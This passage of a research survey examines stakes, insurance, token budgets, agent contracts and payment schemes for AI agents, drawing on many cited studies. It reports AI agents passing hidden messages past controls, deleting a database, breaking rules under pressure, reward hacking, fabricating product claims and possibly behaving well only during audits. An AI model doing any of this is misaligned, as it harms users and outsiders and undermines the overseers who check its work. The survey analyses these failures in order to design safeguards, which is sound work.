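If an insurer can see how careful an agent's owner is and sets the premium accordingly, the owner takes the right amount of care. If it cannot, a fully insured owner has no financial reason to be careful. Insurers could use signed logs to check what an agent did, but not how thoroughly the provider tested it before release.

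The law can also hold another party liable, such as a parent company. This reduces the risk if that party has money to lose and some control over the agent's owner. It also makes it harder for a large firm to protect its wealth by running a risky agent through a subsidiary that has no money.

### Violations that nobody can attribute or define

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish people who cannot pay for the harm they cause from people who are never caught. A stake is posted in advance, so nobody has to find the owner afterwards to collect the money, but someone must still show whose agent did the harm.

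Suppose customer records leak and five agents had access to them. If the shop slashes all five, the guilty agent always loses its stake, but so do the other four. Slashing nobody would let agents leak records without losing anything. If each of an honest agent's four peers has a 5 per cent chance of leaking records by accident during a job, the honest agent loses its stake on 18.5 per cent of jobs. To deter a leak worth $1,000 to an agent, each stake must be about $1,230, and the owner of an honest agent loses about $228 a job on average. Giving each agent separate access, with its own log, would probably be cheaper.

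Some rules are too vague for software to apply. Hua and colleagues contrast a ban on sending money to a particular account with a ban on sending money "to people I don't like". They also cite an agent that reportedly published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A log could prove that the agent published the article, but their system has no rule that could establish whether the article was defamatory. A panel of people or language models could judge such cases, but its mistakes would raise the false-alarm rate or lower the detection rate. Customer complaints would usually be a noisier signal than the panel's judgments.

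Other violations are easy to define, but nobody thought of them before they happened. In some of OpenAI's runs, agents passed messages to one another through a repository meant to supply them with software. A list of permitted destinations would not have caught this, because the repository was on the list. The provider would have needed a promise that agents could read from the repository but not write to it. An agent with a hidden aim can look for gaps like this, and a larger stake doesn't close them.

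### Compensation when deterrence fails

Compensation helps a victim whether or not the prospect of paying it changed anyone's behaviour. This matters because many harms are accidents, and some may come from models that do not respond to their owners' losses. Victims have little certainty of compensation under existing arrangements. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 capped the companies' liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. When a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database in July 2025, the refund depended on the goodwill of Replit's chief executive.

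The stake needed to deter a violator depends on what it gains and how often it gets caught, while the payment needed to compensate a victim depends on what the victim loses, so the two amounts can differ greatly. If an agent deletes a database by mistake, nobody gains anything, so there is no temptation to offset, but the customer may lose $50,000. Verifiable agent insurance pays a fixed amount that the provider chose in advance, which may be far from the actual loss.

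*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) links the payment to the loss. Before an agent acts, a contract sets out what the agent may touch, how to undo a mistake, how to measure any remaining damage and the most the owner will pay. The owner deposits enough to cover that maximum. After a failure, the system first tries to repair the damage, for example by restoring a database from a backup, and then pays for what it could not repair. If the evidence is incomplete or the loss is a matter of judgement, the claim goes to arbitrators. The scheme excludes data leaks and irreversible transfers, because nobody can undo them or put a reliable limit on the loss beforehand.

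In simulated database failures, the scheme reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8 per cent compared with permission checks and repairs alone. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 to 2,470 units. Payouts accounted for 1,198 of the 2,530-unit reduction, and the rest came from letting the agent take fewer risky actions. An ordinary deposit held by one company and paid out under the same rules did exactly as well, so the blockchain is useful mainly when the parties have no company they all trust.

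Such a scheme also needs a large enough deposit and enough scrutiny of claims. In the simulation, a deposit ten times the largest single payout could cover eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. Agents that run on the same model may well fail together, and the deposit would then run out when the most victims needed it. Losses were about five times as high when nobody challenged inflated claims.

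If an insurer pays on the owner's behalf and cannot see how careful the owner was, victims can be compensated but the owner has less reason to take care. Shavell suggests that it may then be better for potential victims to carry the insurance. The shop could insure its own database and recover its full loss, while the provider's stake stayed at risk. If the forfeited stake went to the insurer instead of the shop, the shop would gain nothing by tricking the agent into a violation. The shop would also have less reason to report violations, so the insurer might have to require a prompt report before paying the claim.

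## Token budgets and prices on computation

Unlike taking an owner's stake, limiting an agent's computing requires no evidence of what the agent did, because the limit takes effect while the agent is working. Operators also want limits because agents use so much computing. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, processed 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026.

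### Caps, prices and allowances

People use the word "budget" for three devices. A *hard cap* stops an agent when it reaches a limit. A *price per token* lets the agent continue but charges its owner for every token. A *transferable allowance* gives the agent a fixed number of tokens and lets it sell or pass on unused tokens.

The shop's $12 bonus for a clean release makes careful review worth an extra $3.60 (30 per cent of $12) to the agent's owner, and the computing costs $3. Suppose $3 buys 300,000 tokens. Under a cap of 200,000 tokens, the agent cannot finish a careful review. If the shop instead adds a 25 per cent surcharge on tokens, careful review costs $3.75, and the owner earns more from a careless one. If the shop instead gives the owner 300,000 free tokens that the owner can resell for $3.75, a careful review means giving up that sale, so the allowance discourages care as much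 as the surcharge does.

| Device | Agent that wants to do well | Agent that wants to do little | Agent that wants to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Works normally up to the limit, but may leave a hard job unfinished | Does as little as before | Has less computing to do harm with |
| Price per token | Loses money on checks that cost more than they earn | Earns more by doing less | Goes ahead if the harm is worth more to it than the tokens |
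| Transferable allowance | Can get extra tokens for a hard job | Can sell tokens it should have used | Can collect other agents' tokens |

A cap on computing limits the damage an agent can do without changing what the agent prefers, but it protects less against harms that require little computing. For example, a cap might stop an agent from spending a week searching payment software for weaknesses, but not from deleting a database, which takes only one command.

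A price on computation discourages a harmful action only if the action takes enough computation to make it unprofitable. A few cents' worth of tokens will not deter an agent that gains $1,000 by leaking customer records. Letting agents trade tokens weakens the cap on each agent. If ten agents have 100,000 tokens each and can trade them, the group's total stays at a million, but one agent could end up with all of them.

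### Why caps leak

Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for software that runs agents, describes a hard cap that the operator sets in money, tokens or working time. When a run crosses the cap, the software stops it and reports which limit it crossed. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a soft limit. A Claude model receives a countdown of its remaining tokens and uses it to pace its work, but may go over. Anthropic also enforces a hard limit on each request separately, so an agent that makes 50 requests can use up to 50 times that many tokens.

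Many systems have had no working spending cap. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending from the public bug reports of 21 software projects. The most common problem in its wider catalogue was agents that kept retrying a failed step. Khan searched specifically for such failures, so the collection cannot show how common they are. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a costlier case from late 2025, in which two agents in a research system got stuck asking for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

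Even an operator that sets a cap can miscount spending when agents work in parallel. Suppose two agents share a budget with 10,000 tokens left, and each is about to spend 8,000. Both check the balance before either has recorded its spending, so both go ahead and together they spend 16,000. When Khan reproduced this mistake, the agents overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent when the software locked the balance during each check. Khan's own solution prevents the faulty version from compiling, which protects operators who forget the lock.

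The software must also reserve enough for a call before it knows the call's cost. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the typical figure was 2.5. At the average rate, it would refuse a 50-cent call when $3 of the budget remained. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to underestimate the tokens they still need, even partway through a job, so the agents' own forecasts are not a safe substitute.

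### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan put caps into a wider agreement between an agent and whoever gives it work. Their *agent contract* has seven elements, shown here with examples for the shop's testing agent:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The changed code |
| Output | A report that lists every failed test |
| Skills | The agent may read code and run tests, but not make payments |
| Resources | 30,000 tokens and 50 calls to outside services |
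| Time | 20 minutes |
| Success criteria | The agent has run every required test |
| Termination conditions | The budget or time runs out, the shop cancels, or a serious error occurs |

The contract limits several resources, and it ends when the agent exceeds any one limit. An agent allowed fifty outside calls, for example, must stop after the fiftieth even if it has plenty of tokens left.

When an agent hires others, a *conservation rule* applies. If agent *j* uses *c*ⱼ tokens and the parent has *B*, then

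*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*

The parent agent reserves part of the token budget, usually 10 to 15 per cent, and divides the rest either equally, by expected difficulty, or by negotiation. When an agent finishes, its unused tokens join the reserve in a shared pool.

Suppose a parent has 100,000 tokens and keeps 10,000 in reserve. It expects the coding, testing and review work to need tokens in the ratio 3:2:1, so it divides the other 90,000 accordingly. The agents work one after another:

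| Agent | Allocated | Used | Left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 45,000 | 38,000 | 17,000 |
| Tester | 30,000 | 35,000 | 12,000 |
| Reviewer | 15,000 | 22,000 | 5,000 |

The coder returns 7,000 tokens, which lets the tester and the reviewer exceed their original shares. The group uses 95,000 tokens and stays within the parent's budget. If the coder had started two agents of its own, their tokens would have come out of its 45,000.

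This works well when one operator runs every agent. If the agents had separate owners, the coder's owner would gain nothing by returning tokens, so it might use them up or ask for more than it needed. Ye and Tan propose limits on such requests. The shop could also pay owners for returned tokens, but that would put a price on tokens and reward owners for skipping work.

The software can keep the total allocation to 100,000 tokens, but agents can still use more than they are allocated, because the software gets the token count for a call only when the call ends and cannot stop it midway. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. An overrun of 16,000 would have used up the whole reserve in the example.

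### What the contracts changed

Ye and Tan tested contracts in four experiments with small Gemini 2.5 models. In the largest experiment, a coding agent wrote solutions to 70 programming problems, and a reviewer tested each solution and either approved it or asked for changes. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular reminders of what remained. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit.

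| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Variance | 5.29 billion | 10.1 million |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract reduced token use by 90 per cent and its variance by a factor of 525. Variance squares each difference from the average, which makes the change look larger. The standard deviation fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly 73,000 tokens to 3,200. Before the contract, the standard deviation was twice the average, which suggests that a few very long runs used most of the tokens.

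The contract may have reduced quality. The agents solved 37 problems with a contract and 42 without, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). It is also unclear which part of the contract saved the tokens. The average run used only 7 per cent of its 50,000-token cap, so the cap can rarely have stopped a run. The lower limit on rounds and the reminders probably accounted for most of the savings.

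In the second experiment, three agents worked in sequence to research, analyse and report on 50 topics. Their allocations never exceeded the parent's budget. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but most of this difference came from a single disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run reduced the factor to 1.4.

In the third experiment, agents had to write 24 crisis messages quickly. Contracts cut token use by 23 per cent with no detectable change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, so a limit on rounds can sometimes get a job finished as well as save money.

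In the fourth test, a model attempted 50 logic puzzles under three sets of limits. It got 70 per cent right with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, 76 per cent with a little reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86 per cent with more reasoning and 90 seconds. Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between computing and quality. But the model ran out of time on 26 per cent of puzzles under the strictest limits and on 10 per cent under the loosest, so the deadlines may explain most of the difference.

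### A market that charged for tokens

A price on tokens can lower the quality of agents' work even if no agent knows about the price. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

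Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. The rest of the payment rule depended on the market:

- **Accuracy market.** A wrong answer cost 500 units, and tokens were free.
- **Token market.** Each token the agent wrote cost one unit, and wrong answers cost nothing.

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had a model write a variation on the survivor's prompt. The rewriting instructions contained nothing about the market or what would make a prompt better.

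An agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even in the accuracy market, or use no more than 100 tokens a round in the token market. The first agents were right about 37 per cent of the time and used about 310 tokens, so a typical one would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round in either market. The researchers ran each market ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
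|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral condition, also run ten times, tested rewriting without selection. There were no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten versions of randomly chosen prompts. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though the rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.117). The rewriting model may have tended to add instructions that encouraged agents to work through problems more fully.

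The fairest comparison for each market is therefore with the neutral condition's final accuracy of 67 per cent. Compared with that, fining errors raised accuracy by 27 percentage points and charging for tokens lowered it by 57, and both differences were statistically significant. The accuracy market's higher token use did not differ significantly from the neutral condition's, so rewriting alone could explain it.

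Some prompts in these markets happened to make the model write less, and agents with those prompts stayed solvent longer and became parents more often. The agents did not learn to save tokens, because they never saw the payment rule or their balances, received no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. By the end, the token market's prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". In eight of its ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

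Accuracy fell because the model needed tokens to work out the answer. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. The experiment probably made this link unusually strong, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so it could write out its working only in its replies. They also tested only one model and one kind of problem. Still, a shop that pays agents for every review and charges them for tokens would give them the same reason to cut back on any check that doesn't affect their pay.

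Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, but their averages allow a rough estimate of the fine it would need. The accuracy market's final agents used 283 more tokens on average than the token market's and were right 84 percentage points more often. If tokens cost one unit each and every error is fined, the extra tokens save an agent money when the fine exceeds 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units. A fine of 500 would be enough only if the operator caught more than about two-thirds of errors.

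### Skipped checks and unsafe shortcuts

Selection takes several generations, but a tight limit might also make a single agent skip checks. Anthropic says that lowering Claude's "effort" setting saves tokens partly by reducing the time Claude spends re-reading and verifying its work. In 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was about to run out of context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic also warns that a model shown a clearly inadequate task budget may refuse the job, reduce its scope or stop early. These responses are safer than a hidden shortcut, as long as the agent reports them.

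It is less clear whether scarcity makes agents break safety rules. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks that conflicted with a rule. In one, a traveller had to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but the rules banned flights and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent searched for trains, found none that would arrive on time, and booked a flight.

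Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71.1 to 54.5 per cent, while its task success rate rose from 60.9 to 69.0 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell further, from 69.2 to 46.8 per cent, but its success rate fell too, so breaking rules did not always help. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan first did not prevent the decline in compliance. Shielding the agent's planning component from urgent messages and failed attempts reduced Gemini's loss of compliance from 22 to 13 percentage points, but reduced GPT-4o's only from 17 to 15.

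*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 979 scenarios, each with a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The permitted tool always returned an error, while increasingly urgent messages pressed the agent to finish. The messages applied six kinds of pressure, including shortages of time, money and other resources, and all six made models more likely to use the forbidden tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79 per cent on a measure of this tendency under pressure.

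Neither experiment varied a token cap alone. Jiang and Tang combined scarcity with urgency and conflicting rules, and in *PropensityBench* an agent could finish only by doing something forbidden. A real agent that runs short of tokens can usually stop and report it. The results make it plausible that tight budgets encourage unsafe shortcuts, but they don't show how often this happens. An operator can reduce the risk by giving the required tests a separate budget, so that an agent saves no tokens by skipping them, and by not penalising agents that report an unfinished job.

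### Budgets tied to tested robustness

An operator must also decide which agents should get larger budgets. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes basing the decision on how reliably an agent behaves under difficult conditions, rather than on how capable it is. Three tests measure whether the agent follows instructions when its information is heavily condensed, resists invented claims, and adjusts its position when an ethical dilemma gives it reason to.

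Each of the three test scores qualifies the agent for a tier, and the lowest tier determines its permissions. An agent that reaches tier 4 on two tests and tier 1 on the other stays in tier 1, so high scores cannot make up for a very low one. Higher tiers permit riskier actions, such as hiring other agents, and have higher budget ceilings. The ceiling limits the total penalties an agent could owe on its open contracts, not the tokens it may use.

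A score *R* decays to *R* × e^(−*λt*) after *t* days, where *λ* sets the rate of decay. With *λ* = 0.01, a score of 0.90 falls below a threshold of 0.70 after about 25 days, and the agent must pass the test again to keep its tier. The agent also faces random audits, which are more frequent in higher tiers, and any change to the model cancels its certification.

An agent may delegate a job only to another agent that has qualified for it independently, and the delegating agent remains liable for the result. In the shop, a highly rated reviewer could not pass sensitive work to an untested agent. Without this rule, one well-tested agent could share its permissions with any number of untested ones.

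Baxi's three theorems about the scheme establish less than they appear to. One shows that each agent's exposure can't exceed its tier's ceiling, which follows almost directly from the rules. Exposure here means the penalties written into an agent's contracts, not the harm it can cause, so an agent that deletes a $50,000 database under a contract with a $10 penalty has an exposure of $10.

Under another theorem, owners profit more from making their agents robust than from making them more capable. The theorem assumes that higher tiers offer better-paid work and that fewer agents qualify for it. The model leaves out the cost of improving robustness and gives capable agents no advantage over others in the same tier. In a real market, a more capable agent would probably win more jobs, so its owner would still have a reason to invest in capability.

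The remaining theorem, that the economy never becomes less safe as it grows, is false as stated. Baxi measures safety as the average robustness of the agents, weighted by their exposure. Suppose the economy has one agent with robustness 0.9 and exposure $100. If an agent with robustness 0.6 and exposure $50 joins, the average falls to 0.8. The proof shows that the new agent adds a positive amount to the total, but the average can still fall.

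Nobody has yet tested the scheme in a working market. It applies only to jobs whose results software can verify, and the reliability of its budgets depends on its audits. Baxi proposes changing the test questions regularly and using at least three different models to judge the answers, which would make the audits harder to prepare for. But an agent that could recognise an audit and behave well only then would still qualify for the larger budget.

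## Payments based on incomplete or noisy measures

In the market that charged agents for tokens but not for errors, accuracy collapsed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) predicts this kind of result. When a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them, paying for those parts draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

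### Speed and care

Suppose a review agent divides 10 units of effort between speed, *a*, and care, *c*, and the shop can measure only speed. The review is worth √(*ac*) to the shop, so it is worth nothing if either *a* or *c* is zero.

If the shop pays a flat fee and asks for an even split, an agent with no reason to prefer a different split will comply, and the review is worth √(5 × 5) = 5. If the shop pays for speed, an agent that wants only money puts all 10 units into speed, and the review is worth √(10 × 0) = 0. Even a bonus of one cent per unit of speed has this effect, because the agent earns nothing for care.

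An agent that also cares about the quality of the review will respond less sharply. If it maximises √(*ac*) + *ba*, where *b* is the strength of the reward for speed, the value of the review is 5/√(1 + *b*²):

| Reward for speed, *b* | Speed | Care | Value to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

A small reward does little harm here, and it can be worth paying if it makes the agent work more. Suppose a flat fee gets 4 units of effort, split evenly between speed and care, for a value of 2. A modest bonus that gets 10 units, with 8 on speed and 2 on care, raises the value to 4. A larger bonus that shifts the split to 9.9 and 0.1 lowers the value to about 1.

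Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. For an agent that does not mind risk, it comes to

bonus per unit of speed = *x* − *ky*

where *x* and *y* are what one more unit of speed and one more unit of care are worth to the principal, and *k* is the amount of care the agent gives up for each extra unit of speed. If *x* is $3, *y* is $4 and *k* is 0.5, the best bonus is $1. If *k* is 0.9, the shop should charge the agent 60 cents for each unit of speed. If speed and care help each other, so that *k* is −0.5, the bonus should be $5, which is more than the speed itself is worth.

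Weak incentives work better than strong ones when an important part of the work goes unmeasured, competes with the measured part for the same effort, and gets a reasonable amount of attention without a bonus. The best contract has no bonus if the agent can shift effort freely and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, as a review is without care. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder in a hurry might neglect details that the homeowner cannot specify in advance.

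Flat pay works in their model because people are willing to do some work without extra pay. An owner that buys tokens is not, since every unit of effort costs it money. To get the benefit of flat pay, the shop would have to supply the computing itself and stop the owner from keeping or reselling what the agent doesn't use. The agent's training and instructions would then determine how carefully it worked.

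The shop can also change what each agent is allowed to work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal with two agents should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, with stronger incentives for the first. The shop could pay one agent by results for fixing failed tests and another a flat fee for security reviews. They also recommend the tightest limits on outside activities where performance is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission has a financial reason to get back to work after a private phone call, which an official on a fixed salary lacks. By the same logic, the shop should be especially wary of letting its security reviewer take paid work from other clients during a review.

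### Adding more measures

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask argument to AI agents. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on an evaluation without doing what the evaluation was supposed to encourage. In their model, an agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what its principal wants. If the evaluation has 60 per cent of the influence, any part of the work it omits gets only 40 per cent of its proper weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts too little effort into every omitted part.

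Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Five tools make 10 pairs and 20 tools make 190, so the share of interactions that anyone checks falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs. This assumes that a fixed share of the pairs matters, which may not hold for an agent that uses most of its tools separately. They propose a test that gives the same model more tools and measures the quality of its unevaluated work, but they have not run it.

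A single overall score can control more than one dimension of quality if it rises with each part of the job in the right proportion. For example, a payment equal to a share of √(*ac*) is a single number, and it makes the even split the most profitable choice. They therefore go too far in arguing that a single score controls only one dimension, however good the evaluator is. The shop cannot use this payment, though, because it cannot observe √(*ac*).

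### Harm to outsiders

Even a perfect measure of what the principal values leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose a testing agent can save the shop $10 by running heavy tests against another company's live server, which costs that company $30. The shop and the agent's owner can share the $10, so both gain, but the three parties together lose $20. Closer monitoring by the shop would not help, because the shop has no financial reason to object. Tying the agent's pay more closely to the shop's interests could make matters worse, since the agent would look harder for such savings.

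Someone has to make the shop or the owner bear the $30 cost, for example through a fine, legal liability or a stake that pays outsiders. That again requires measuring the harm, and the other company may know only that its server was slow, not why.

### Targets that conflict with rules

Experiments with promised bonuses, such as those by Su and by Belotti and colleagues, found no detectable effect on how well agents performed. But performance targets can strongly affect which actions agents choose. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), Ling, Han and Wang introduced EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which an economic goal conflicts with a rule. Many of the rules protect outsiders. For example, an agent under pressure to cut costs must not set wages below the legal minimum.

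Each agent acted through software tools, so the researchers could check the wage it set or the trade it made. The pressure to break the rule came from a performance target alone in some cases, from the user's request in others, and from a third party, such as a manager or client, in the rest. The table shows how often each model's actions broke the rule.

| Model | Target only | User's request | Third party's pressure |
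|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 17.3% | 32.6% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0% | 30.4% | 26.7% |
| o3-mini | 18.0% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 43.1% | 48.1% |

Overall violation rates ranged from 8.5 per cent for GLM-5 to 40.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. These rates exclude cases in which the agent took no action, which matters most for GLM-5. When users asked it to pay less than the minimum wage, it did nothing in 71 per cent of cases and broke the rule in 57 per cent of the rest, or 17 per cent of all cases.

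Agents sometimes broke a rule more often when given only a target than when a user openly asked them to break it. One rule limited how much of a fund an agent could hold in a single risky asset. Given only a target for returns, GPT-5.4-mini broke the limit in 92 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 94 per cent, but none of the eight models broke it when a user asked them to. The minimum-wage cases showed the opposite pattern, with violation rates of at most 25 per cent with a cost target alone and at least 44 per cent when users asked.

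Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with a memory of earlier periods. The target became harder every ten periods in the incentive condition but stayed at its starting level in the control condition.

| Periods | Target fixed, both tasks | Rising target, fund | Rising target, wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–20 | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| 21–30 | 0% | 84.0% | 43.8% |

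These are averages over the eight models, which differed widely. In the last ten periods of the wage task, the target was 2,200 yuan a month and the legal minimum was 2,320. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never paid less than the minimum, while Qwen3-Max always did. The fund task shows that a single test may reveal little about a model's behaviour. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the limit in only 2 per cent of the separate cases with a target, but in at least 90 per cent of decisions once no legal trade could meet the rising target.

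The control shows that the harder targets caused the violations. But the agents could meet those targets only by breaking a rule, and nobody paid them for doing so. The experiment therefore shows that many models broke a rule to meet an otherwise impossible target instead of reporting the conflict. It does not show how violations would change with the size of a payment.

### Fabricated product claims

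Competition for sales can also override an instruction to be honest. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues had language-model agents write listings for products from real catalogues. Each agent saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and was told to claim only attributes the product really had. The researchers counted an added claim as a fabrication if the product's full record did not support it. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were still 63 to 80 per cent across the models.

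The researchers also tried six ways of asking for honesty, including an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about complaints and lost reputation helped much, and only with two of the four models. Under one form of pressure, the warning reduced fabrication to 48 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma 3 27B stayed at 81 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B at 72 per cent.

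However, the pressure came from the prompt, not from money. One version made beating competitors the agent's "ONLY objective", and another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers". Agents that fabricated were therefore choosing between two conflicting instructions. A shop whose prompts stress sales as strongly might get similar results, but a commission on sales alone might have a weaker effect.

A stake can discourage such lies if buyers learn the truth soon after they pay. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods at fixed prices. A seller made $4 on a good product with an honest label and $6 on a poor product labelled as good. In one version, buyers could only rate sellers, while in the other, sellers could also back a label with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully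 challenged the label. When sellers made the deposit, selling a good product honestly earned more per item, on average, than selling a poor one as good, as long as buyers challenged more than a quarter of the false labels.

Allowing deposits reduced sales of mislabelled goods from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13 to 3 per cent of all sales. Each average comes from only five runs, and the results varied widely. Deposits made little difference when sellers received messages about a price war. Mislabelled sales then averaged 8.0 per run with deposits and 9.8 without.

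### A penalty based on complaints

A platform may never learn whether a seller's claim was true. Yang and colleagues argue that a payment rule can still work if lies produce more complaints than honest listings do. Their rule, CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), uses only a seller's complaint rate and current reputation. Reputation, *r*, runs from 0 to 1, and sellers with a better reputation get more sales.

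Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The complaint rate is therefore

*D* = *d*(*r*) × *H* + *e* × (1 − *H*) + random noise

Here *H* is the share of buyers that the seller's fabrications harm, *d*(*r*) is the chance that a harmed buyer complains, and *e* is the chance that a satisfied buyer does. Harmed buyers complain less often about a seller with a good reputation, because they are less likely to question its claims. The platform sees *D* but not *H*.

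After each round, the seller regains a fixed fraction of its lost reputation, then loses

*P* = *s*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

The strength of the penalty is *s*. To protect honest sellers, the platform ignores complaints up to a rate *τ*, the tolerance band. It sets *τ* by assuming that the sellers with the fewest complaints are honest, using their complaint rate to estimate *e*, and adding a margin. The factor 1 + *λr* increases the penalty for each complaint above the band when the seller has a better reputation, to make up for the complaints that trusting buyers don't make.

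In the simulations, *e* was 5 per cent, *τ* was about 7.5 per cent and *λ* was about 3.6. That value of *λ* corresponds to harmed buyers complaining 4.6 times as often about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. Suppose the chances are 92 and 20 per cent, and a dishonest seller harms half its buyers:

| Seller | Complaint rate | Above the band | Severity | Penalty, with *s* = 1 |
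|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | 0 | Any | 0 |
| Dishonest, almost no reputation | 48.5% | 41 points | 1 | 0.41 |
| Dishonest, almost perfect reputation | 12.5% | 5 points | 4.6 | 0.23 |

Without the rising severity, the trusted liar's penalty would be only 0.05. Even with it, the penalty is smaller than the unknown liar's, because the trusted liar receives few complaints and the band exempts a larger share of them.

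Yang and colleagues compared seven policies in simulated markets with 30 sellers. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 89 per cent under CARP without the tolerance band, 91 per cent under a flat penalty and 96 per cent under three established methods that track complaints over time. The researchers measured welfare by combining the losses from misled buyers and from honest sellers' missing sales, and CARP did best on this measure with all four models. But the simulated buyers complained according to the same equation the researchers used to design CARP. The results show that the rule works when its assumptions hold, but real complaints may not follow them.

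A seller could also try to fabricate just enough to stay within the band. If it calculated the amount perfectly, it would mislead only 2.3 per cent of buyers. Language models told to try this miscalculated and fabricated far more, misleading 24 to 35 per cent of buyers while their reputations collapsed. Sellers that miscalculate might therefore do a platform more harm than those that get the amount right.

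### The note that made agents respond

The penalty had almost no effect on what the agents wrote until the researchers added a reflection note called SPARC. Each agent knew its reputation and that sales depended on it, but the prompt did not explain that fabrication lowered reputation. When an agent's reputation fell, software added a note to its prompt that attributed the fall to the latest changes to the listing, with an instruction to reverse them. The note did not mention honesty or fabrication. In a second version, the note stayed in the prompt after the first fall.

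To find out whether agents were reacting to the penalty or merely to being told to reflect, Yang and colleagues compared four groups:

| Group | Could lying lower reputation? | Note |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Neutral |
| C | Yes | Neutral |
| D | Yes | Reflection note |

Group A could lie freely, and its prompts contained nothing that might make it cautious. The neutral note was a placebo that asked agents to review how they had organised their work. It was about as long as group D's reflection note and appeared in the same rounds.

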